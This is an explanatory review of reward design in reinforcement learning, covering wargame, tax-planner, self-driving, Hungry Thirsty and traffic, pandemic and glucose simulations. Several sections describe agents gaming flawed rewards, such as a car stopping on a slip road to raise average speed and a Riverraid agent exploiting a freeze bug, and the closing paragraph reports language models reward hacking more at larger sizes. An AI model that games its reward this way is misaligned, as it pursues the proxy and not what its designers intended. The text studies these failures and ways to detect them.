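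*NetForge RL* (2026) simulates the defence of a computer network. In its ransomware scenario, the defender earns 5 for isolating an infected machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If p is the chance that a machine is infected, isolating it earns 5p − 2(1 − p) on average, ignoring the small penalty for acting. This is positive when p is above 2/7, so the defender should isolate any machine that is more than about 29 percent likely to be infected. In scenarios with industrial equipment, the defender loses 10,000 if a controller is physically destroyed. If the penalty for a false alarm were still 2 there, a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the destruction would be enough to offset it, and the defender might isolate nearly everything.

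Equal weights can also hide large differences. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) trains a coordinator for wildfire missions on four losses: burnt area, the cost of that area, emissions and casualties. It divides each loss by the most the region could suffer, then gives each a weight of 0.25. In a region with 10,000 people and 50,000 hectares (invented numbers), 100 deaths and 500 burnt hectares are each 1% of the maximum. But if cost and emissions rise in proportion to burnt area, the 500 hectares count three times and weigh as much as 300 deaths. If only 100 people lived there, the 500 hectares would weigh as much as three deaths. A fire that crosses the region's boundary adds a further penalty of 1, as much as burning the whole region and killing everyone in it.

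A designer can also make the penalty for a loss depend on how much is left. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which describes the shaped Generals.io agent mentioned earlier, uses a potential based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' armies, with similar terms for land and castles. Losing half an army therefore lowers the potential equally whether the army had 20 soldiers or 200. As with any potential-based shaping, this penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

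### The last turn

Many hex-grid wargames end after a fixed number of turns, which gives agents a reason to be reckless on the last turn. Suppose a unit can attack a stronger enemy and do 20 points of damage, but would lose 100 points when the enemy replied. In the middle of the game this is a bad move. On the last turn it gains 20 points because the game ends before the enemy can reply, whereas a real commander would still need the unit the next day.

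Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this in Atlatl, a wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each unit starts with 100 points of strength, and a side scores one point for each point of damage it does. Once a unit falls below 50, the game removes it and gives the opponent its remaining points. Holding a city earns 24 points per phase, so a whole unit is worth a little over four phases in the city. The agent doesn't train on this score directly, but on

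R = max(ΔS, 0) × (current strength / starting strength) + B

where ΔS is the change in score since the previous step, the strengths are totals for the agent's side, and B is 25 on the final step and 0 before that. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a doctoral dissertation, calls this the Boron reward system.

A step that lowers the score earns zero rather than a negative reward. If the agent does 40 points of damage in one step and suffers 60 in a later one, its score falls by 20, but it has still earned up to 40 in reward. The loss matters only because a weaker force earns less from later gains. Suppose an agent loses a quarter of its strength. This reduces its future reward by 100 if it would otherwise have earned another 400 points, but by only 10 if it would have earned another 40. The formula therefore makes the last-turn problem worse, because a loss after the last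 gain doesn't reduce the reward at all.

The bonus of 25 is meant to correct this. Black and Darken say it discourages units from moving within the enemy's reach on the last turn. It isn't clear from the formula why it would, because the agent receives 25 whatever condition its units are in. The bonus might have an indirect effect, for example if the agent's behaviour changes how soon the game ends. Multiplying the bonus by the surviving share of strength would penalise late losses directly, and losing a quarter of the force would then reduce the bonus by 6.25. The designer could also let the enemy reply once more before calculating the final score.

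Black and Darken used the same reward to compare two ways of showing the agent the board. On a 5×5 board, an agent that saw its surroundings in detail and distant areas in summary averaged 225 points against a scripted opponent. An agent that saw the whole board averaged −489. Both did badly on a 12×12 board, with averages of −909 and −1,307, while the scripted player averaged 129 against a copy of itself. A designer who saw only the poor results might have adjusted the reward weights, although changing what the agent saw made a large difference.

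### A planner that sets taxes

The Atlatl reward multiplies gains by surviving strength instead of subtracting losses from gains. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) also uses multiplication, in this case of equality by productivity, to balance the two. Its simulated economy has four workers who collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each worker's reward rises with its money, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the labour it has done.

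A fifth agent, the planner, sets income tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. Everyone learns at once, so workers adapt to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers. The planner's reward at each step is the change in

equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

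Penalising workers for labour caused an exploration problem. In a revised version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) subtracted 0.21 from a worker's reward for each move or item gathered and 2.1 for building a house. Under their formula for the value of money, a worker's first 10 coins add about 7.6 to its reward. After the penalties for gathering and building, about 24 moves would cancel out the rest. A beginner that makes more moves than that before finishing a house gets less reward than it would by doing nothing, and Zheng and colleagues found that such workers could settle on doing nothing. They therefore introduced the labour penalties gradually, followed by taxes. They also gave the planner an entropy bonus, so that workers experienced many different tax rates before the planner settled on a schedule.

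### A product compared with a sum

Suppose a planner can choose between three tax systems, whose results are invented here. The last two columns multiply equality by a weight of 50 or 150, then add productivity.

| Tax system | Equality | Productivity | Product | Sum at weight 50 | Sum at weight 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | **110** | 130 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 60 | **30** | 85 | 135 |
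| Full redistribution | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 70 | **170** |

The product selects moderate taxes, but no weighted sum can. In a weighted sum, moderate taxes beat no taxes only if the weight on equality is above 133, and beat full redistribution only if it is below 80. The same difficulty arose in Deep Sea Treasure, where a weighted sum could find only the two extremes. A product can reach some of the outcomes in between because it falls sharply when either factor is low.

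The product also gives the same ranking if the designer counts money in cents instead of coins, which multiplies productivity by 100. With a sum, the designer has to change the weight to keep the same ranking.

When the reward is equality multiplied by productivity, the two trade off in proportional terms, so doubling equality makes up for halving productivity, wherever the economy starts. A designer who cares more about equality could square it before multiplying, but would then have to choose the exponent, much as other designers choose a weight.

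Writing out the formula for four workers reveals another set of weights. If x₁ to x₄ are the workers' coins after tax, from poorest to richest, then

equality × productivity = 2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄

If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins, the product of productivity and equality is 66.7. If the richest worker has 200 coins instead, productivity rises from 160 to 260, but equality falls by the same factor and the product is still 66.7. The planner gains nothing from the richest worker's extra coins unless it taxes them. Each coin it takes from that worker and shares out equally adds 1 to the product, as long as the order of the workers stays the same. Taking a coin from the poorest worker and sharing it out subtracts 1. The designers never chose these weights, which follow from the way the formula measures equality.

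### What the planner achieved

In the 2020 experiments, equality was 47 percent higher and productivity was 11 percent lower than with no taxes, so the product of the two was about 31 percent higher. The product was also 16 percent higher than under the next best system, a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

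This comparison favours the planner, because Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same product they used to judge the results. Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare and assumes a simpler economy in which one worker's choices don't affect another's income. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues tested the formula more fairly by trying many values for how strongly earnings respond to tax and using whichever worked best. The planner's lead in the product was then 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. When they trained and judged the planner on a weighted sum of the workers' welfare, its lead was 8 percent with four workers and 2 percent with ten.

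The ranking of the other tax systems also depended on the objective. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of US federal income tax on the weighted sum, but the US system often did better on the product.

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people recruited online, who played a simpler version without trading and earned real money. The product of equality and productivity was significantly higher than with no taxes, but about the same as under Saez's formula and the US system. The learned schedule beat all three on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People behaved differently from the trained workers, for example by blocking each other's access to resources.

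### Shifting income to pay less tax

Some workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. As an invented example, suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 + 50 = 100. A worker who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60.

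The trick works only if the rate falls at higher incomes. If the tax is 10 percent on the first 100 coins and 50 percent above that, the steady worker pays 20 coins and the alternating worker pays 60. The simulations fit this explanation. Workers shifted income under Saez's formula and the learned taxes, both of which had rates that fell over some income ranges, but not under the US system, whose rates only rise.

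The workers maximised exactly the reward that the researchers had given them, but they exploited the tax schedule that the planner had set. Zheng and colleagues describe taxation as a form of reward shaping, since it changes what each worker gains from an action. The planner is like a reward designer whose agents exploit gaps in the rules. Unlike most designers, it keeps learning as they do so, and its own reward already includes the effects of their tax avoidance. It can therefore leave a loophole open if closing it would lower the product of equality and productivity.

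### Who chooses the objective

Zheng and colleagues don't endorse their tax rates for a real economy. Their simulation is small, its workers care only about themselves, and a single number represents each worker's skill. The workers can respond to a tax by working less or at different times, but they can't emigrate, hide income or vote.

Better simulations would still leave open what the planner should maximise. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the definition of social welfare strongly affects the resulting policy, and that designers and users have to choose it. It gives maximising the reward of the lowest-income worker as one alternative. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) uses automated tax policy as an example of what the sociologist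 Max Weber called instrumental rationality, the efficient pursuit of an end set by someone else. Its imagined system aims only to reduce inequality. In the simulated economy, that aim alone would favour full redistribution, which Zheng and colleagues found made incomes almost equal but productivity very low.

The later simulator *TaxAI* (2023) lets users set separate weights for inequality and welfare, so they have to state the trade-off. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) kept the product of equality and productivity when it compared new planners in the AI Economist's world. Its own method achieved much higher equality than a standard planner while keeping productivity about the same, so it would rank higher under any rule that values both. A rival method was also designed to raise equality, but productivity fell so much that its product was lower than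 the new method's.

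## Self-driving cars: reading a designer's assumptions from the weights

Writing out the AI Economist's formula term by term reveals weights that its designers never chose. Researchers applied similar arithmetic to nine published reward functions for driving and found that under seven of them, a car earns more by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

### Nineteen papers and eight checks

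In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues for driving research. They examined ten arbitrarily chosen papers in full detail. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the auditors wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

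They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a problem, and failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
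| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9, one of them for a racing game |
| Loopholes | Trained agents exploit the reward | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters is not in the sum | 10 of 10 |
| Redundancy | Two components measure the same outcome | No count |
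| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards include penalties for changing lanes, turning the wheel and leaving the centre of the lane. Good drivers mostly avoid these things, but each penalty can discourage good driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a mild loophole, a racing agent took a poor line round the track because its reward favoured staying near the middle.

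Some of these judgements are subjective. There is no agreed list of what a driving reward must include, so Knox and colleagues used their own, which includes travel time, collisions, obeying the law, passengers' experience and pollution. The checks on preference and risk are less subjective because they rely on arithmetic.

### A safe trip, a parked car and a crash

Knox and colleagues compare three imaginary trips, in which the car reaches its destination safely, stays parked, or drives well until it crashes halfway. They add up the undiscounted reward for each and check whether the completed trip scores highest, the parked car second and the crash lowest.

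If they do, the next step is to find how much risk makes driving no better than parking. Let p be the chance that a trip ends safely, and G the total reward for a trip. The break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(safe) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two reward functions that passed the preference check was for turning left at a junction. David Isele and colleagues published it in 2018. The car loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe turn takes 4 seconds, and the time limit is 20 seconds.

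| Trip | Time penalty | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 steps, −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 steps, −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 steps, −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe turns for every crash. The turn is about 20 metres long, and the car covers half of that before it crashes, so the break-even distance per collision is

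(0.835 / 0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km

A car that crashes once every 110 metres therefore earns as much reward as one that never moves, and a car that crashes slightly less often earns more by driving than by staying still.

The other reward function that passed was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second, which is about 2,300 at the car's average speed. It also subtracts 1 for every second that passes, so the car loses 120 if it parks until the two-minute limit but only 31 if it completes a trip safely. Driving therefore scores the same as parking if the car crashes once for every 25 safe trips of 40 metres each.

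Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They plotted the human rates on a chart, but the ratios in their text imply roughly the following:

| Driver or reward function | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| Left-turn reward, break-even | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive reward, break-even | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 |
| Average driver aged 16 or 17 | about 75,000 |

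The comparison is slightly unfair because turning left across traffic is riskier than driving along an average stretch of road. But even if a car made one such turn per kilometre and the rest of the road were perfectly safe, the break-even rate would still be one collision every 5.6 km. Giving the parked car a reward of 0 instead of −1 raises the original break-even distance only from 0.11 km to 0.26 km. To match even the drunk teenager's collision rate, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

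Most of the seven reward functions that failed the preference check reward progress or speed so heavily that a collision hardly matters. The one published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre. Knox and colleagues list its damage measure as running from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.00002, so the penalty for wrecking the car cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Over a one-kilometre route, the car scores 1,003 for a safe trip, 501 for a trip with a crash and 0 for staying parked. Another reward function, from 2019, subtracts 10 for a collision, which the car earns back in about a fifth of a second at the best speed.

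A safe trip earns the most under all nine reward functions, so the low penalties don't imply that an agent would crash on purpose. In most of these tasks a collision also ends the episode, and the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. The low penalties matter when a safe trip is uncertain, for example in fog, and the car could wait instead.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

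A designer might argue that a low collision penalty helps exploration. A beginner crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked, as the delivery robot stayed in its dock. Knox and colleagues accept this, but point out that the right penalty for a beginner is too low for a skilled driver. They suggest setting the true reward to reflect the risk people would accept, starting training with a smaller collision penalty, and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The AI Economist's designers phased in their labour penalties in a similar way.

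Choosing the true reward is still hard. In the preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to define a reward component for progress. They found a problem with the obvious choice, the share of the route covered. Suppose one taxi always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both cover half the route on average, so they receive the same reward for progress, but the researchers would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

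They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that the components add up without separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. This turns the weights into estimates of what people would pay for safety, comfort or time, which outsiders can at least compare with other evidence.

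The checks take a lot of manual work, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes parts of them as impractical, though it found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. Nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages undesirable behaviour in every traffic situation. The review proposes software that generates critical scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks.

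### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

All eight designers who described their process to the auditors had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then tested how this method affects the reward.

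Their test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and when it does, it has to go back to the water. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true aim is [0, 0, 1, 1], where the numbers are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. Designers may use other numbers to help the agent learn, for instance by rewarding it for drinking.

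Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning and ranked the functions by how well the agents fed themselves. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the agent was fed for an average of 46 steps per episode when trained with DDQN, but almost never when trained with A2C. This was one of the most extreme of many cases, so some of the gap was luck. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 steps for DDQN and about 3 for A2C, still a significant difference.

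Thirty people then had an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Each had taken an in-depth course on reinforcement learning, used it in research or studied its methods. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They tried about four reward functions each. Of the participants, 97 percent shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn from the true reward.

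Booth and colleagues found two kinds of failure:

- **Overfitting.** Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One of their discarded reward functions did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.
- **Invalid rewards.** Sixteen of the 30 (53 percent) submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted in at least some layouts. Most of these worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

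The 68 percent figure rests on a lenient standard. A discarded reward function counted as "clearly better" if it gave four more fed steps per episode, and with several discarded functions and three algorithms, there were many chances for one to meet that threshold. But some differences were large. One participant rejected a reward function that gave 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

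The 53 percent doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, because Booth and colleagues calculated the best policies directly. Most participants had rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good. Under these rewards, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and loses 1 on the other, averaging roughly 0.17 per step. An agent that goes to eat earns 1 per step at the food, but it gets thirsty after about ten steps on average and then loses 1 on every step of the walk back.

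Like the bicycle's designers, this participant judged the reward for each step separately, while the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up. The study tested people on one toy problem under time pressure, but a real driving reward has many more components and is harder to check.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One defines the task and is used to compare agents, and the other is a setting of the learning algorithm that the designer can adjust freely.

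### Treating the reward as evidence

If designers often get the reward wrong, an agent might do better not to take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The reward is therefore only weak evidence about what the designer wants in other situations.

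In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Write **w̃** for the weights Alice states, **w\*** for the weights she has in mind, and **φ̃** for the amount of each terrain the robot would cross on Alice's training map if it followed **w̃**. The model is

P(**w̃** | **w\***) ∝ exp(β **w\***·**φ̃**)

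where β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible **w\***. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in **φ̃** is zero, and it makes no difference what weight multiplies it. Alice's reward therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, even if the weight she wrote down for it was 0.

Suppose each square of dirt gives a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to −5, 0 and +5 as the reward for a lava square (the numbers are invented). It can take a short route over four squares of dirt and two of lava, or a long one over ten squares of dirt.

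| Route | Lava = −5 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | −4 | 6 | **−4** | −14 |
| Long | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−10** |

A robot that takes Alice's 0 at face value drives over the lava. So does a robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises the average reward. To stay on the dirt, the robot also has to be cautious, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case.

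Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents on maps of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, then tested them on maps with 5 percent lava. Their cautious agent entered the lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. This held even when the agent had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square.

The method also helped with a form of specification gaming. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Alice's reward did not indicate which sensor to trust, so the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The researchers compare this to the boat race, where earning points did not always mean winning.

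The robot would have avoided the unfamiliar squares even if they had been worth +5, so its caution can make it miss rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be a better use of the uncertainty. Their method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available measurements.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes that last assumption and requires only that the agent can estimate a probability for each candidate reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of finding one that works in all of them, then combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence.

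Booth and colleagues take their results as support for inverse reward design, since 25 of their 30 participants wrote a reward that worked in the easy layouts but only 14 wrote one that worked in all of them. Five participants wrote rewards that led to bad behaviour even in the easy layouts. This is a problem for the method, because the agent would have treated that behaviour as evidence of what they wanted. The method also models a designer's mistakes as random, but many participants made the same mistake of rating single steps.

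### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can also test a reward function before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares two rankings of the same examples of behaviour. One comes from a person and the other from the total reward. (Booth and Knox are among the authors, so much of the evidence in this section comes from one circle of researchers.) The coefficient is

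σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

Their example adds a gamble to the three trips from the driving audit. A safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The gamble is a trip with a 90 percent chance of arriving safely and a 10 percent chance of crashing, so it earns 4 on average. The reward ranks the gamble above the parked car, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Setting the crash reward below −90 would raise σ to 1.

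The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the outcomes. CARLA's reward function, which ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked, orders two pairs differently from the person and still scores 0.33. A designer should therefore check which pairs differ as well as the score.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does adding potential-based shaping, provided the examples start from the same situations. The person needs to rank enough varied examples but doesn't need to know the true reward. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 examples closely matched scores based on 1,200.

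Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Each practitioner saw an expert's ranking of 12 examples and chose both with and without the coefficient.

| Information provided | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

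Without the coefficient, more than half the participants did no better than guessing. But the "expert" ranking came from the true measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. The study also did not account for the time needed to rank the examples.

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two. In the moon lander study of January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues gave a second group of participants the coefficient to use while adjusting the weights. This group's agents reached the landing pad in 63 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for the group without the coefficient, and its members reported less effort and frustration. The groups were small and the results varied widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also assumed that the eight components were enough to describe the task, so participants only had to find the weights.

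Ma and colleagues used the coefficient in Gran Turismo and found that a high score on recorded driving doesn't guarantee good driving after training. The designer therefore still has to train the agent, watch what it does and add any new behaviour to the examples.

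## Traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations: what stronger agents do with a wrong weight

A designer may mistake a flawed reward for a sound one because the agent trained on it behaves well. A stronger agent, with a larger network or a longer training run, may expose the flaw by finding strategies that the weaker one missed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by giving agents of different strengths the same flawed reward.

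### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a motorway with a slip road or at a bottleneck. In the pandemic simulation, modelled on Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or maintains restrictions each day on a five-level scale. In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic every five minutes. In the fourth, it plays the Atari game Riverraid.

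For each simulation, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and one or more proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. The proxies contain three kinds of error. A proxy with a wrong weight has the right components but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with a wrong concept (an "ontological" error in their terms) measures something other than the aim, such as speed instead of travel time. A proxy with a wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area.

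| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too low | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too low | Weight | No | No |
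| Pandemic | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too low | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights caused harm, compared with four of the five other errors. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, and a different wrong weight might have caused more harm.

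### Four ways to make an agent stronger

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, changing the number of learned parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward to fall. Since a larger network doesn't always make a better agent, they also tried three other changes:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with this proxy.
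- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
- **Observation quality.** In the pandemic, more random testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

### The car that stops on the slip road

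The traffic simulation is the clearest case. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed and the average rose.

Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, and each has 2 km to go (the numbers are invented). If the car on the slip road merges, it averages 20 metres per second and the others drive at 22. If it stops, the others drive at 25.

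| | Average speed (m/s) | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 21.9 | 91 |
| Car waits 5 minutes so far | 23.8 | 91 |
| Car waits 10 minutes so far | 23.8 | 106 |
| Car waits an hour so far | 23.8 | 256 |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed stays at zero however long it waits, but its travel time can grow without limit. Average speed and travel time agree fairly well in ordinary traffic because drivers rarely park on slip roads.

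*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reported the true rewards of agents trained on the same task. A standard model of human driving scored −2,280. Agents trained on the true reward scored −930, while those trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad as the human model.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of strategy a phase transition. Merging and blocking are different strategies, so results from networks that merge don't help much in predicting what happens once a network learns to block.

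The pandemic agent's behaviour changed more subtly. Without a political cost in the reward, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed strain. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The policy was better by the proxy's two aims, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the public's likely anger at restrictions with no visible cause. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights in its version of the task: 10 on infections, 0.1 on the level of restrictions, 0.01 on smooth changes, and 10 on political cost, which the proxy leaves out.

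The glucose case depends even more on what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money. Many people would think the first agent treated the patient well and the second did serious harm.

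In Riverraid, rewarding agents for surviving without shooting worked well, since larger networks flew the plane better and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

### Detecting the shift

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector was given a trusted policy, usually from a small network, that people had judged acceptable. It ran the untested policy and compared the probabilities the two policies assigned to each action in the same situations. Two detectors averaged these differences over a run, using different distance measures, and a third used their range.

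The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task | Problematic policies | Average, Jensen-Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
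| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages nearly failed on the blocked slip road, the most harmful case. A user would also have to know in advance which detector suits the problem.

A second measure, the F1 score, makes the detectors look better than they are. It combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. At the best possible threshold, all three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task. But seven of the ten policies there were problematic, so flagging all ten would also score 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824.

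The test was small, with 74 policies. One of the researchers labelled them by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier.

### Do stronger agents always game more?

The simulations are still in use. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) uses the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks to test reward design from written descriptions. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that the proxies in all three lead to bad policies, but they did not vary network size and so did not repeat the test of abrupt shifts.

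Some recent evidence from language models fits the original pattern. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible reward hacking only above a certain model size, at a rate of 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

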